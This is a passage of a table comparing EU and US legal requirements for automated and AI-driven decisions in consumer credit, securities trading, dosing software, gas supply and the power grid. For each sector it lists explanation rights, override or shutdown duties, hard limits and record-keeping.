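| Consumer credit, EU | GDPR, if the decision is effectively automated | AI Act, December 2027 | No specific limit | AI Act logs, December 2027 |
| Consumer credit, US | Reasons for a refusal | No specific duty | No specific limit | Application file for 25 months |
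| Securities trading | No duty to explain each order | Kill functionality in the EU | Credit and size limits in the US | Order records |
| Dosing software, EU | GDPR, only if no clinician really decides | AI Act, August 2028 | Protection against dangerous amounts under device law | AI Act logs, August 2028 |
| Dosing software, US | No general right for patients | Depends on the device | Depends on the device, with specific rules for insulin controllers | No general duty to log each AI output |
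| Gas supply, EU | Excluded from Article 86 | AI Act, December 2027, if a safety component | Depends largely on national safety law | AI Act logs, December 2027, if a safety component |
| Gas pipelines, US | None | Annual check of plans for manual operation | Pressure-limiting devices | Control-room records, not AI decisions |
| High-voltage grid, US | None | Automatic load shedding | Operating limits with a deadline for returning within them | Security logs for 90 days, not AI decisions |
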